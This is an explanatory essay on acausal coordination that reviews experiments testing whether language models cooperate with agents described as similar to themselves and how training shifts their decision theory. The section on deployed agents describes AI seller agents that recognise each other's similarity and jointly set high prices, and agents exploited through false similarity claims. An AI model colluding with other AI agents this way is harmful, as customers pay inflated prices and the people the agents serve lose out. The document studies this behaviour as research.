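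Jermyn's explanation can fit almost any habit after the fact, because we can say that people have a cohort if the habit is common and lack one if it is rare. To test the idea, researchers would first have to measure how closely people think others' decisions match their own. They could then see whether this is a better predictor of who recycles or pays extra tax than what people regard as normal.

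People also seem to apply the argument selectively. One commenter knew many people who voted but felt no personal duty to recycle, usually because companies have much more influence. The simpler explanation is that they feel a duty to vote but not to recycle, though they may instead think they have a bigger cohort as voters than as recyclers. The argument would also apply to many small risks and nuisances, such as cycling without a helmet, but hardly anyone uses it for those.

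A commenter from New Zealand used something like this reasoning to decide whether to vote for TOP, a small party that had failed to enter parliament at the previous election. The commenter thought that perhaps more than 30% of TOP's potential voters were deciding in the same way, expected its support to fall, and so didn't vote for it. TOP won about half as many votes as before.

But the commenter only predicted what the others would do and responded to it, as Buresh did in Hofstadter's game, and that isn't coordination. The result doesn't show that they were reasoning alike, because TOP could also have lost those votes if its supporters had each decided separately that it had no chance.

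## Do language models cooperate with agents like themselves?

In experiments on people, it is hard to tell whether players cooperate because of evidential reasoning or because they like and trust each other. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are easier to test. Researchers can give a model the same game many times, changing only the number that describes how similarly the other player decides. They can also change the payoffs and check whether the model's choices shift as evidential decision theory (EDT) predicts.

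### How models play when nobody mentions similarity

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models on one-shot games, including a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator got 0. They told each model to maximise its own points and gave it no information about how the other player reasoned. The recent models defected nearly every time, whether or not they wrote out their reasoning first, but GPT-4o, an older model, cooperated about half the time. On a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates, the average across four games was 0.072.

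People cooperate more often than this. In Shafir and Tversky's experiment, 37% cooperated when they didn't know the other player's move. But the models' low baseline is useful, because if a model defects by default and then cooperates when it learns that the other player is similar, general niceness can't easily explain the change.

Some experiments find a higher baseline. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play repeated games, most of them ten rounds long. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Repetition gives a player a causal reason to cooperate, since the other player can punish a defection in the next round. That reason disappears in the last round, where Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated but Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time.

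Reciprocity explains this behavior better than evidential reasoning does. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after the other player cooperated and less than 5% of the time after the other player defected. Also, its opponents were simple programs, such as one that repeats the other player's last move, so they didn't reason as it did.

### What a similarity score changes

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) added a similarity signal, which is a statement of how often another agent makes the same decisions as the agent receiving it. They used the *CoopEval* prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs, and told each model that the other agent's decision-making was, for example, 60% similar to its own. The prompt added that both agents were independently trying to maximise their own points and that both had seen the similarity score. Nine models each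 answered ten times at every score from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten percentage points, each time with a probability of cooperating.

| Model | Cooperation as the score rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from 0% to 100%, reaching 100% at a score between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when the score is 80%, then falls back to 0% |
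| GPT 5.4 mini | Stays at 0% |
| GPT-4o | Mixes cooperation and defection at every score, with a slow rise |

Ten answers is a small sample. If each were either "cooperate" or "defect," seven cooperative answers out of ten would be compatible with a true cooperation rate from about 40% to 90%. But chance can't explain why six models moved from complete defection to complete cooperation.

The payoffs were the same at every score, so someone following causal decision theory (CDT) would defect every time, as GPT 5.4 mini did. Its explanation at a score of 100% was that defecting is better whatever the other player does, and that both players will defect because they reason the same way. Sidney Nagel could not get past much the same argument in Hofstadter's postal game.

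Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a similar explanation for defecting at 100%, although in one of its answers at 80% it had calculated that cooperating was worth more. Perhaps a score of 80% leads models to calculate with probabilities, while 100% leads them to argue that two identical reasoners will both see that defecting is dominant. But the pattern changed when Kundu and colleagues told Claude that the score came from a particular test. Its cooperation then rose steadily with the score and was generally high from 60% upwards.

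Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes responded to the mere mention of similarity, cooperating after being told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. That prompt gives an evidential reasoner very little information to calculate with.

### What does "60% similar" mean?

The switch to cooperation should depend on how a model interprets the score. One interpretation is that the score is the chance that both players make the same move. Call this chance *c*. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the expected points are:

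- Cooperate: 2 × *c* + 0 × (1 − *c*) = 2*c*
- Defect: 1 × *c* + 3 × (1 − *c*) = 3 − 2*c*

Cooperating is better when 4*c* > 3, or *c* > 0.75. In one of its answers at 80%, Claude used this calculation and compared 1.6 points for cooperating with 1.4 for defecting.

Another interpretation is that the other player copies the model's decision with probability *s*, the score, and otherwise defects. Cooperating is again worth 2*s*, but defecting is now worth 1, because the other player defects either way. Cooperating is therefore better when *s* > 0.5. One of Qwen's answers at a score of 40% used this interpretation, comparing 0.8 with 1.0, and found the 50% threshold.

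| Score | Cooperate (either interpretation) | Defect, if the score is the chance of matching | Defect, if the score is the chance of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

The two thresholds require the same link between the players but measure it differently. If the other player copies the model half the time and otherwise defects, their choices match half the time when the model cooperates and always when it defects. The average of these two rates is 0.75, which is Lewis's *c*.

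In this game, cooperating scores higher on average only if α, Daley and Sadowski's term for the chance that the other player simply matches one's move, exceeds 0.5. This threshold doesn't depend on assuming that the other player otherwise defects, because defecting against an independent player gains one point whether that player cooperates or defects. One of Gemini's answers gave the same result.

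With scores in steps of ten percentage points, a model that treated the score as the chance of copying would start cooperating at 60%, and one that treated it as the chance of matching would start at 80%. The six models reached full cooperation somewhere in that range, so the main experiment doesn't distinguish between the two interpretations.

### The similarity equilibrium

Kundu and colleagues built the copying interpretation into a theory of how similar agents play. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a similarity equilibrium, a player who considers a change assumes that each other player will make the same change with probability *b* and otherwise carry on as before. With two players, it is an equilibrium for both to play *s* if, for every alternative *s′*,

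u(*s*, *s*) ≥ *b* × u(*s′*, *s′*) + (1 − *b*) × u(*s′*, *s*)

where the first strategy in each bracket is the player's own and u is her payoff.

Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma plan to defect, which gives them 1 point each. A player who switches to cooperating gets 2 if the other switches too, which has probability *b*, and 0 otherwise. The average is 2*b*, so switching is better if *b* is above 0.5. If both instead plan to cooperate, they get 2 points each. A player who switches to defecting expects *b* + 3(1 − *b*), or 3 − 2*b*, which is more than 2 if *b* is below 0.5. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only equilibrium when *b* is above 0.5, and mutual defection is the only one when *b* is below 0.5.

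When *b* is 0, the theory reduces to Nash equilibrium. When *b* is 1, everyone plays the shared strategy that is best for each of them, as in Hofstadter's superrationality and Roemer's simple Kantian equilibrium. Kundu and colleagues use the concept to describe how models behave and don't try to settle whether that behaviour is rational. A follower of CDT would reject the behaviour for any *b* above 0.

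To test the theory, the researchers raised the benefit that a cooperator gives the other player while keeping the cost of cooperating at one point. In one version, mutual cooperation paid 5 and defecting against a cooperator paid 6, which lowers the copying threshold from 0.5 to 0.2. In another, these payoffs were 10 and 11, which lowers the threshold to 0.1. If models instead treat the score as the chance of matching, their thresholds should be 0.6 and 0.55.

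Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost every time once the score reached somewhere between 10% and 30%, which is close to the copying thresholds and far below the matching thresholds. Multiplying all the payoffs by three or ten, which leaves both thresholds unchanged, made no noticeable difference.

Fischer's theory of human cooperation needed this kind of test. A general liking for similar agents would not explain why these models' switching point moves with the payoffs. Gemini also followed the theory more closely when the researchers let it reason for longer. Its cooperation rose gradually when it reasoned little, but switched sharply at about 50% when it reasoned a lot.

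The models' written explanations fit the same account, though they are weaker evidence because an explanation may not reflect what produced the answer. Kundu and colleagues had another language model check the explanations for 17 kinds of reason. Maximising one's own payoff was important at every score, and the explanations seldom mentioned the combined welfare of both players. Appeals to superrationality became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of explanations.

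The models were less consistent when the wording changed. "30% different" means the same as "70% similar," so an evidential reasoner should respond to both in the same way. With the "different" wording, Gemini's choices changed little, but Gemma cooperated only if the other agent was 0% different, and Claude always defected.

### Groups of three and other games

Voting involves far more than two people, so it matters whether models respond to similarity in larger groups. Kundu and colleagues tested a game in which three players each have one point to keep or contribute. The game multiplies contributions by 1.5 and divides them equally, so each contributed point gives every player half a point.

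A player who keeps her point has 1 point, plus whatever she gets from the others' contributions. If she contributes, she gets half a point from her own contribution. Each of the other two joins her with probability *b*, which adds a total of *b* points on average. Contributing is therefore better when 0.5 + *b* > 1, or *b* > 0.5, the same threshold as in the two-player game.

The models contributed much less than this predicts. Gemini often contributed at scores of 60% and above. But Claude never did, Gemma did so only at 100%, and neither Gemma's nor DeepSeek's contributions ever exceeded 42%.

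At a score of 50%, a model that contributes can expect one extra contribution from the other two players, which is just enough to break even. Kundu and colleagues point out that the chance of both joining in is only 25%. That may explain why models hesitate, but it isn't a good reason to keep the point, because there is also a 50% chance that exactly one joins, and one extra contribution is worth half as much as two.

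The theory also poorly predicts the models' choices in a game where two sellers each choose a price from $2 to $5. If they choose the same price, each earns that amount. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus $2, and the other earns the lower price minus $2. When the similarity score is above two-thirds, the only similarity equilibrium is for both to choose $5. But Gemma chose $5 only at a score of 100%, and then only about 60% of the time. DeepSeek mostly chose low prices at 100%.

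Models may also interpret the score differently in different games. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. At a similarity score of 0%, Gemma always drove straight, on the reasoning that a completely different player would do the opposite and swerve. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, models usually treated a dissimilar player as an independent one who would defect.

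### When the score comes from coin tosses

An evidential reasoner should consider what a similarity score is based on. If two agents agree about decision theory puzzles, they may well make the same choice in a prisoner's dilemma. A score based on matching coin tosses gives them no reason to expect that.

Kundu and colleagues told five of the models that the score came from one of ten sources. Seven were published tests on subjects such as moral dilemmas, personality and career interests, and an eighth was the prisoner's dilemma experiment itself. In the other two, an outside process had tossed coins or rolled dice for each agent, regardless of what the agent said.

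The source of the score made surprisingly little difference. Gemini and Claude cooperated more as the score rose, even when it came from coin tosses or dice. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated these scores as noise, yet when the random results matched perfectly, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. Irrelevant similarities can sway people too. Kundu and colleagues cite a study in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

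The test was a little unfair to the models, however. After describing the coin tosses, the prompt still stated that the other agent's decision-making was, for example, 80% similar to the model's. A model that relied on this statement more than on the description of its source could reasonably cooperate. The models did have some warning, because the prompt included an instruction to think hard about how important the source was.

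Agreement on real tests can also overstate the chance that one agent copies another, because some answers match by luck. When the researchers compared the models' answers, most pairs agreed between 62% and 99% of the time, except on a set of very hard academic questions, where they agreed much less. On one set of moral questions with two options each, random answers agree 49.4% of the time. If two models agree on 70% of those questions, and all agreement beyond luck comes from copying, the chance of copying is about 41%.

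Even 41% may be too high, because some of the questions are easy. One is whether a lifeguard should rescue a struggling swimmer or ignore them, and two models can agree about that while disagreeing about the prisoner's dilemma.

The models then played one another with the measured similarity scores. Mutual defection gives each player 1 point, and mutual cooperation gives each 2. Average payoffs were 1.73 points with scores from the moral questions and 1.02 with scores from the hard academic ones. So the moral test produced far more cooperation, but this doesn't show that it measured the right kind of similarity. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score in the main experiment. If it also defects here, a partner that cooperates because the two gave similar moral answers gets nothing.

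Models are also poor judges of how similar they are to each other. When the researchers asked each model to read another's answers and explanations and estimate how alike they were, the estimates were high even for the hard academic questions. Tewolde concludes in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that similarity can induce cooperation that is "poorly grounded" and that agents tend to overestimate how similar they are.

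### Does it matter whether the other agent is the same model?

A model might cooperate with a copy of itself because it expects the copy to make the same decision, or because it favours its own kind. Za, Panos and Čuhel (2026) tested these explanations separately in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, a study of seven models and more than 200,000 decisions. They varied whether the other player was the same model and whether the two players' decisions were correlated. When decisions were correlated, the models cooperated as much with a different player as with a copy.

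Evidential decision theory (EDT) predicts this result. Under EDT, a shared name matters only as evidence that two agents will make the same choice, so it should not increase cooperation once the model knows they will. If the models simply favored their own kind, they would have cooperated more with the copy.

The same study also found that an identical instruction to be "rational" had opposite effects on different model families. This may be because the models apply different standards of rationality, as followers of EDT and CDT do.

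An earlier experiment changed only what models were told about the other player's identity, and its results are harder to explain. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) used a 20-round game for two players. In each round, both players received 10 points and chose how many to contribute to a common pool, which was multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. Each model was told that it was playing either "another AI agent" or a model with its own name. In the first two studies, models told they were playing a namesake were misinformed, because GPT-4o was really playing Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick was playing Qwen3.

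The researchers also told each model to put the group first, told it to put itself first, or gave it neither instruction. The table shows how much the average contribution changed, in points per round, when a model was told it was playing itself.

| Model | Study 1, both put the group first | Study 1, both put themselves first | Study 2, both put the group first | Study 2, both put themselves first |
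|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

Evidential reasoning could explain the rise among selfish models in Study 1. A player who contributes a point gets 0.8 back, a loss of 0.2. If the other player also contributes a point, the first player gets 1.6 back. She therefore expects to gain by contributing if her decision makes the other player's contribution more than 25 percentage points more likely, and a selfish model might well expect its decision to make a copy's contribution that much more likely.

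That explanation can't account for the fall in contributions among models that put the group first. Every contributed point adds 0.6 to the group's total whatever the other player does, so learning that the other player is similar gives such a model no reason to contribute less. Long and Teplica suggest that these models may have become wary of defection, but are not sure why.

Study 2 reworded the instructions, stopped reminding the models each round whom they were playing, and stopped asking for their reasoning. The differences mostly shrank to half a point or less, and some changed direction. In Study 3, four real copies of the same model played together. With instructions to put the group first, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to about 2.5 points more when it was told it was playing copies of itself. With instructions to be selfish, Qwen3 also contributed more when told this, but Llama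 4 contributed less.

Naming the other player's model is therefore a poor substitute for describing how that player decides. The 20 rounds also gave the models ordinary reasons to cooperate, such as encouraging the other player to contribute later. Some gaps of two or three points appeared in the first round, before the models had any history to respond to, but they already knew that 19 more rounds were coming.

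### Can models work out for themselves that they are similar?

Outside experiments, agents are unlikely to be given a reliable score of how similar they are to each other. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) studied agents that infer similarity from behaviour instead. According to Kundu and colleagues, these agents saw either a full history of their play with each other or a record of how both had played against the same computer-controlled characters. The agents planned their moves carefully, and they consistently reached stable cooperation where standard game theory predicts mutual defection.

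Meulemans and colleagues explain this with a model of an agent that is uncertain about both its own decision-making and the outside world. If the agent has reason to think that another agent behaves as it does, it treats its own leaning towards cooperation as evidence that the other will cooperate too. The tickle defence doesn't rule this out, because the agent can't fully predict its own choice. Meulemans and colleagues call the solution an embedded equilibrium, because the agent regards itself as part of the world it is predicting.

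However, agents that have played each other before may cooperate for other reasons. An agent may return past favours or predict the other's next move from its record. The more accurate that prediction is, the less evidence its own choice adds about what the other will do. The version with computer-controlled characters is closer to acausal coordination, because two agents can learn that they behave alike without having played each other. Kundu and colleagues avoided the problem by showing their agents only a score, so their experiment can't show whether models would notice a real similarity unaided.

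### From prompts to deployed agents

In the score experiments, several models did the calculation that EDT recommends and acted on it when the prompt supplied the numbers. In one respect this is stronger evidence than any available for voters, because the models' choices changed with the strength of the link while each move's own effects stayed the same.

A deployed agent negotiating a purchase may not know that the seller's agent runs on the same model. Models are bad at recognising even their own writing. *Know Thyself?* (2025) reports a "systematic failure in self-recognition" across the models it tested. Two agents built on the same model may also have different instructions, tools and users, and any of these could make them decide differently.

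The experiments also gave models an exact goal. A purchasing agent, by contrast, might have instructions to get a low price, treat suppliers fairly and finish by noon, with no table of payoffs from which to calculate a threshold. Nobody gained or lost anything from the points in the games, so the results can't show whether a model would behave the same way when its choice had real consequences.

Results for one model may not apply to its successor. In Affonso's repeated games, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over several versions. A company that replaces one model with another therefore can't assume that its agents will respond to similarity as before. Kundu and colleagues chose models partly for their low cost and mostly had them reason only briefly, so stronger models might follow the theory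 more closely or be less likely to rely on a score because of its source.

Other people could exploit an agent that trusts similarity scores too readily. A seller could tell a buyer's agent that the two are 95% similar, so that the agent cooperates, and then defect. Kundu and colleagues warn against using scores that nobody can verify. Accurate scores can also cause harm. In the pricing game, two sellers who recognise their similarity and both choose $5 count as cooperating, but their customers pay $5 for something that would have cost $2 if the sellers had competed.

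## Can AI systems learn this reasoning from human data?

If voters, recyclers and dieters already tie their choices to those of similar people, human writing is full of examples of acausal coordination, and a model trained on that writing could pick up the habit. This gives a reason to doubt what some people once expected, that AI systems might coordinate acausally one day but would not learn to do it from watching humans.

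The evidence about people supports only part of this argument. People often do their share, but few clearly infer other people's choices from their own. A model that copied their behavior might cooperate without reasoning this way.

Developers train a language model in stages. They first train it to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, most of it by people. They then adjust it so that human raters like its answers, and let it practise tasks that a program can grade, which is a form of reinforcement learning. Acausal reasoning could enter by at least four routes:

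- Imitation. The text describes people who vote, share and keep their word, and the model behaves as they do.
- Written arguments. The text includes Hofstadter's columns and decades of debate about Newcomb's problem, and the model repeats or applies what it has read.
- Raters' preferences. Raters favour answers that sound cooperative, so training makes such answers more common.
- Working it out. The model is good at reasoning in general, and when a prompt describes a copy of it, it concludes that the two will probably choose alike.

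Each route should lead to different behavior. A model that imitates people should cooperate even when nobody mentions similarity. A model that relies on written arguments should do best on famous puzzles and worse on unfamiliar ones with the same structure. The effect of raters' preferences should appear only after the model is trained on their ratings. A model that works out the answer should respond to the payoffs and to how strongly the participants' choices are linked, and more reliably when it has more time to reason.

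### Does copying people make a model cooperate?

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, gave GPT-4o a one-shot game for four players. Each player could keep some money or put it into a pot that was doubled and divided equally among all four. The model contributed in 96% of trials when it answered immediately, but in only 33% when it first worked through 15 steps of reasoning. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also cut contributions by more than half.

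The researchers then compared ordinary models with versions designed to reason before answering. The table shows how many times each model cooperated in 100 trials of a prisoner's dilemma.

| Developer | Ordinary model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o and o1) | 95 | 16 |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version) | 96 | 3 |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 3 | 0 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with extended thinking) | 100 | 96 |

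Li and Shirado compare this with an experiment by Rand and colleagues, in which people who decided faster contributed more. Psychologists dispute what that experiment shows about people, but a model that had learned generosity from human text, and then reasoned against it, would behave much as GPT-4o did. Training on ratings from people who like generous answers could produce the same behaviour, so the results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

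Evidential decision theory (EDT) is a poor explanation for the 96%. A player gets back 50 cents for each dollar she contributes, so she breaks even only if her decision is evidence of one more dollar from the other three players combined. That requires the chance that each of them contributes to rise by a third, or about 33 percentage points. In the earlier Beta model, it rises by exactly that much for somebody who thinks every contribution rate is equally likely. So even a player who knew nothing about the others would only break even, and the prompt gave GPT-4o no reason to think the other players were similar to it.

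A model that imitates people could become at most as evidential as they are. In the experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated between 2 and 21 percentage points more when they didn't know the other player's move than when they knew or guessed that she had cooperated. A model fitted perfectly to those choices would reproduce a gap of that size, but the choices include no example of the jump from no cooperation to complete cooperation that several models made as their similarity scores rose.

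A model could also learn about social projection without projecting. After training on enough psychology, it might correctly predict that a student who agrees to wear a sandwich board will expect most other students to agree. To test whether the model projects, researchers could run it many times on one game and ask for both its move and its forecast of another player's move. If the runs that cooperated also forecast more cooperation than the runs that didn't, the model would show the same pattern as people. As with people, the forecast might have influenced the move, so the researchers would also need to vary which question they asked first.

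### Are models repeating what they have read?

When asked directly, models mostly give the non-causal answer to Newcomb's problem. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, a blog post from June 2025, tested nine models, and all nine chose one box, though one first declined to answer. An informal survey in early 2026 found the same for seven newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.

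The models are not simply repeating what most philosophers think. The blog post reports that 73% of philosophers who specialise in decision theory favour taking both boxes and 20% favour taking one. But in a 2013 survey of LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded, 63% favoured one box and 7% favoured both. The forum's members have written a great deal about the problem, and the amount of text affects what a model learns, as do the writers' credentials.

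The 2026 survey went on to replace the $1,000,000 with $1,001, which makes the opaque box worth only a dollar more than the transparent one. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010.01

EDT now recommends taking both boxes, unless the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to both boxes, as a follower of EDT should when the prize shrinks this much. Grok calculated roughly the same two figures but still took one box, apparently because that was the familiar answer. Claude also took one box, but its explanation assumed that the predictor would be right, in which case one box is better by a dollar. These were single conversations, so another run might have gone differently.

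The framing of the prompt also matters. In another informal test, Claude Fable 5 took both boxes by default and one box when the prompt told it to ignore what most philosophers think. Its default answer may therefore have partly reflected expert opinion.

Some early results also suggest that models hadn't learned what the puzzles have in common. The 2025 blog post mentions pilot tests in which models were less likely to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma than to take one box in Newcomb's problem, although Lewis showed that the two problems have the same structure. One would expect this difference if their training data had more about Newcomb's problem than about the twin prisoner's dilemma.

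### Why do more capable models lean towards EDT?

Unfamiliar questions are a better test than famous ones. DTBench, a benchmark created at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has 537 handwritten multiple-choice questions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes most of them as original and written by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld. The benchmark includes 407 capability questions with correct answers, such as what causal decision theory (CDT) recommends in a given story. Random guessing scores 40% on these. The other 130 questions are about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it would take one box, and have no agreed answers.

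Oesterheld and colleagues, who published the questions in 2024, found that the models with the best capability scores also agreed most with EDT on the attitude questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports the same pattern among recent Claude models, and adds that both scores rise when a model has more computing time to think. The DTBench researchers have since compared developers and found that the correlation between capability and disagreement with CDT was 0.97 for Anthropic's models and 0.55 for OpenAI's (a perfect correlation is 1).

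This is the best evidence that models work out the answer for themselves. It contrasts with Li and Shirado's games, in which more reasoning led to less cooperation, but the two findings are compatible. Thinking longer about a reliable predictor makes it clearer that the prediction will match the choice, while with an anonymous stranger it makes it clearer that keeping the money earns more.

Models may also favor EDT because they understand it better than CDT. *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, a thesis from the University of Latvia, tested 15 models on 64 problems generated by varying the story, the payoffs and the probabilities. On average, 84% of a model's choices agreed with EDT. But the models correctly answered 93.8% of the questions about EDT and only 48.7% of those about CDT, and a model that doesn't know what CDT recommends can hardly follow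 it.

This can't easily explain why the most capable models lean furthest towards EDT, since they should be the least confused about CDT. Perhaps all models have the same bias towards EDT and the weaker ones apply it badly. Oesterheld and colleagues checked this by looking at groups of questions, each about a single scenario. A model's overall capability still predicted its attitude after they controlled for how well it understood that scenario. The check isn't conclusive, because a few questions are a noisy measure of understanding, and the overall score may have captured understanding that those questions missed.

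The effect of capability is also hard to separate from that of training date. Among Anthropic's flagship models, disagreement with CDT tracks release date as closely as it tracks capability. Newer models are trained on newer text, which includes more discussion of decision theory and may include text written by other models. If one company trains on LessWrong and other companies train on the output of that company's models, the forum's opinions could spread without any model deriving them through reasoning.

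### Is it really EDT?

The benchmark sorts answers into those that agree with EDT and those that agree with CDT, so a follower of functional decision theory (FDT) can easily look like a follower of EDT. When Anthropic looked at what Mythos 5 wrote before answering the attitude questions, it found 102 cases in which the model worked out what FDT or a related theory recommends. In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always chose the answer they shared. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT and not with EDT, and it chose the FDT answer ten times.

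One of those cases was a version of the blackmail letter that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, with a scandal in place of the termites. The company could pay $100 million or risk losing $150 million, and Mythos 5 refused to pay. It gave the FDT argument that paying doesn't change whether there is a scandal. But it also named the paper the puzzle comes from and noted which answer the question "expected." Because the model recognised the puzzle, we can't tell whether it did the reasoning without that help.

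FDT fits Claude Opus 4.7 less well. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of that model's system card, quotes Yudkowsky's suggestion that the trend towards EDT is really a trend towards something the benchmark can't measure. In comments on the review, a DTBench researcher went through 17 questions on which the model did not consistently give the EDT answer. Only two or three were clear cases in which FDT might explain the difference. On 13 of the 17, EDT and FDT give the same answer, and Opus 4.7 sometimes or always gave a different one.

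The researcher excluded another 16 questions because a model could give the "CDT" answer for unrelated reasons. One is whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her new agent will behave more like a follower of CDT than of EDT. Opus 4.7 answered no all four times, which could mean that it favors CDT or that it considered the warning unnecessary.

In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a research note from 2026, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT 100 times out of 100 when asked for their favourite theory. They most likely got this preference from written arguments, because thinking about the prisoner's dilemma would not give a model the name of a theory published in 2017. But a model may not use the theory it prefers. Fable 5 took both boxes by default in the informal test, which FDT says not to do.

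### What do raters teach?

Human raters could pass on a decision theory to a model even if they have never heard of one. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) analyses agents that try to win an overseer's approval. Suppose a rater reads a model's answer to Newcomb's problem and scores it by how much money she expects it to earn. The model then learns to take one box if she reasons evidentially and both boxes if she reasons causally. If she instead scores the model on what it actually wins, her own decision theory no longer matters, and what the model learns depends on how the training turns winnings into behaviour.

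Most raters probably never see Newcomb's problem, but they could still influence how a model answers it by rewarding answers that sound kind, thoughtful or cooperative. Some critics of rating-based training blame it for giving models non-causal decision theories, and point to early tests in which models trained this way took one box. But those models' training text also included arguments for taking one box. To show that raters made the difference, researchers would have to compare a model's answers before and after the rating stage.

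### Training a model against its copies

Later training can also undo what a model learned from human text. An experiment on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how. The researchers wrote 32 prompts, each describing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and told the model that the other player was another instance of itself reading the same prompt. The prompts never used words such as "prisoner," "cooperate" or "decision theory." In one, two market stalls each decide whether to hold or cut their prices. In another, each player writes a haiku, and all that matters is whether it mentions a river.

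In the market game, each stall gets 1 point if both hold and 0 if both slash. If only one slashes, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. The researchers collected 16 answers to each prompt and scored each answer by its average result against the other 15. Training then raised the probability of answers that scored above the group's average and lowered the probability of the rest.

It is easy to work out what this rewards. Suppose there are *n* answers and *k* of them cooperate.

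- A defector meets *k* cooperators and earns 2 points from each, for a total of 2*k*.
- A cooperator meets *k* − 1 other cooperators, earning 1 point from each, and *n* − *k* defectors, losing 1 point to each. Her total is 2*k* − *n* − 1.

The defector is ahead by *n* + 1 points in total. Each answer has *n* − 1 opponents, so on average the defector is ahead by

(*n* + 1) / (*n* − 1)

With 16 answers, this is 17/15, or about 1.13 points, no matter how many others cooperate. The group's average score is *k*/*n*, so it rises with every cooperator.

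| Cooperators out of 16 | Score of each cooperator | Score of each defector | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| 12 | 0.47 | 1.60 | 0.75 |
| 4 | −0.60 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 0 | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In any mixed group, cooperators score below the average and defectors above it, so training reinforces defection until everyone defects and earns nothing. Training compares each answer with the alternatives while holding the other 15 answers fixed, which is how a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) compares her options.

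The copies act differently only because a language model chooses its words partly at random. A reader's comment on a Redwood Research post uses this randomness to explain the general argument. Once a model's overall way of behaving is fixed, chance decides which action it takes on a given occasion, so the action isn't correlated with anything in its surroundings and has only causal effects. The reader doubts that the connection with CDT is deep, since it depends on the actions being uncorrelated. If the two copies in each game made the same random draws, they would always choose the same action. A cooperator would then always earn 1 and a defector 0, so the same kind of training would reward cooperation. Scoring whole groups by their average would also favour cooperation.

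Bell and colleagues had already proved a related result in 2021 about learners that estimate the value of each action. In the situations they studied, the reward can depend on the learner's general policy as well as on its action, as when a predictor has studied the policy. If such a learner keeps exploring enough, it can only settle on CDT-like behaviour.

### What the training changed

After 70 rounds of training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On the DTBench attitude questions, Kimi changed 24 answers from EDT to CDT and two from CDT to EDT. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this lopsided towards CDT would happen about five times in a million.

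Only three of the 24 questions were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Seven involved a predictor, and most of the others involved several parties or a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is worthwhile only if others cooperate too. So the training affected Kimi's answers to problems it had not practised. Kimi still answered almost 90% of the capability questions correctly, which suggests that it hadn't become confused about the theories.

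Kimi's written reasoning shows where some of its original views came from. At the start of training, it first wrote that slashing prices was the dominant choice. It then mentioned superrationality and Hofstadter, concluded that the other stall would make the same choice it did, and held its price. It also wrote that many such puzzles are "designed to elicit this cooperation." By the end of training, it still noted that the other stall ran the same model, but concluded from this that both would slash their prices.

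Before training, Kimi never agreed that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma was irrational. Afterwards it agreed 18 times out of 20, but mentioning LessWrong brought back its earlier view. When asked whether *LessWrong* recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, it said no all 20 times, both before and after training, and concluded in its reasoning that cooperation is rational. The second question may simply be easier to answer politely. Still, it seems that Kimi had learned both sides of the debate from text, and that the training changed which side it defaulted to.

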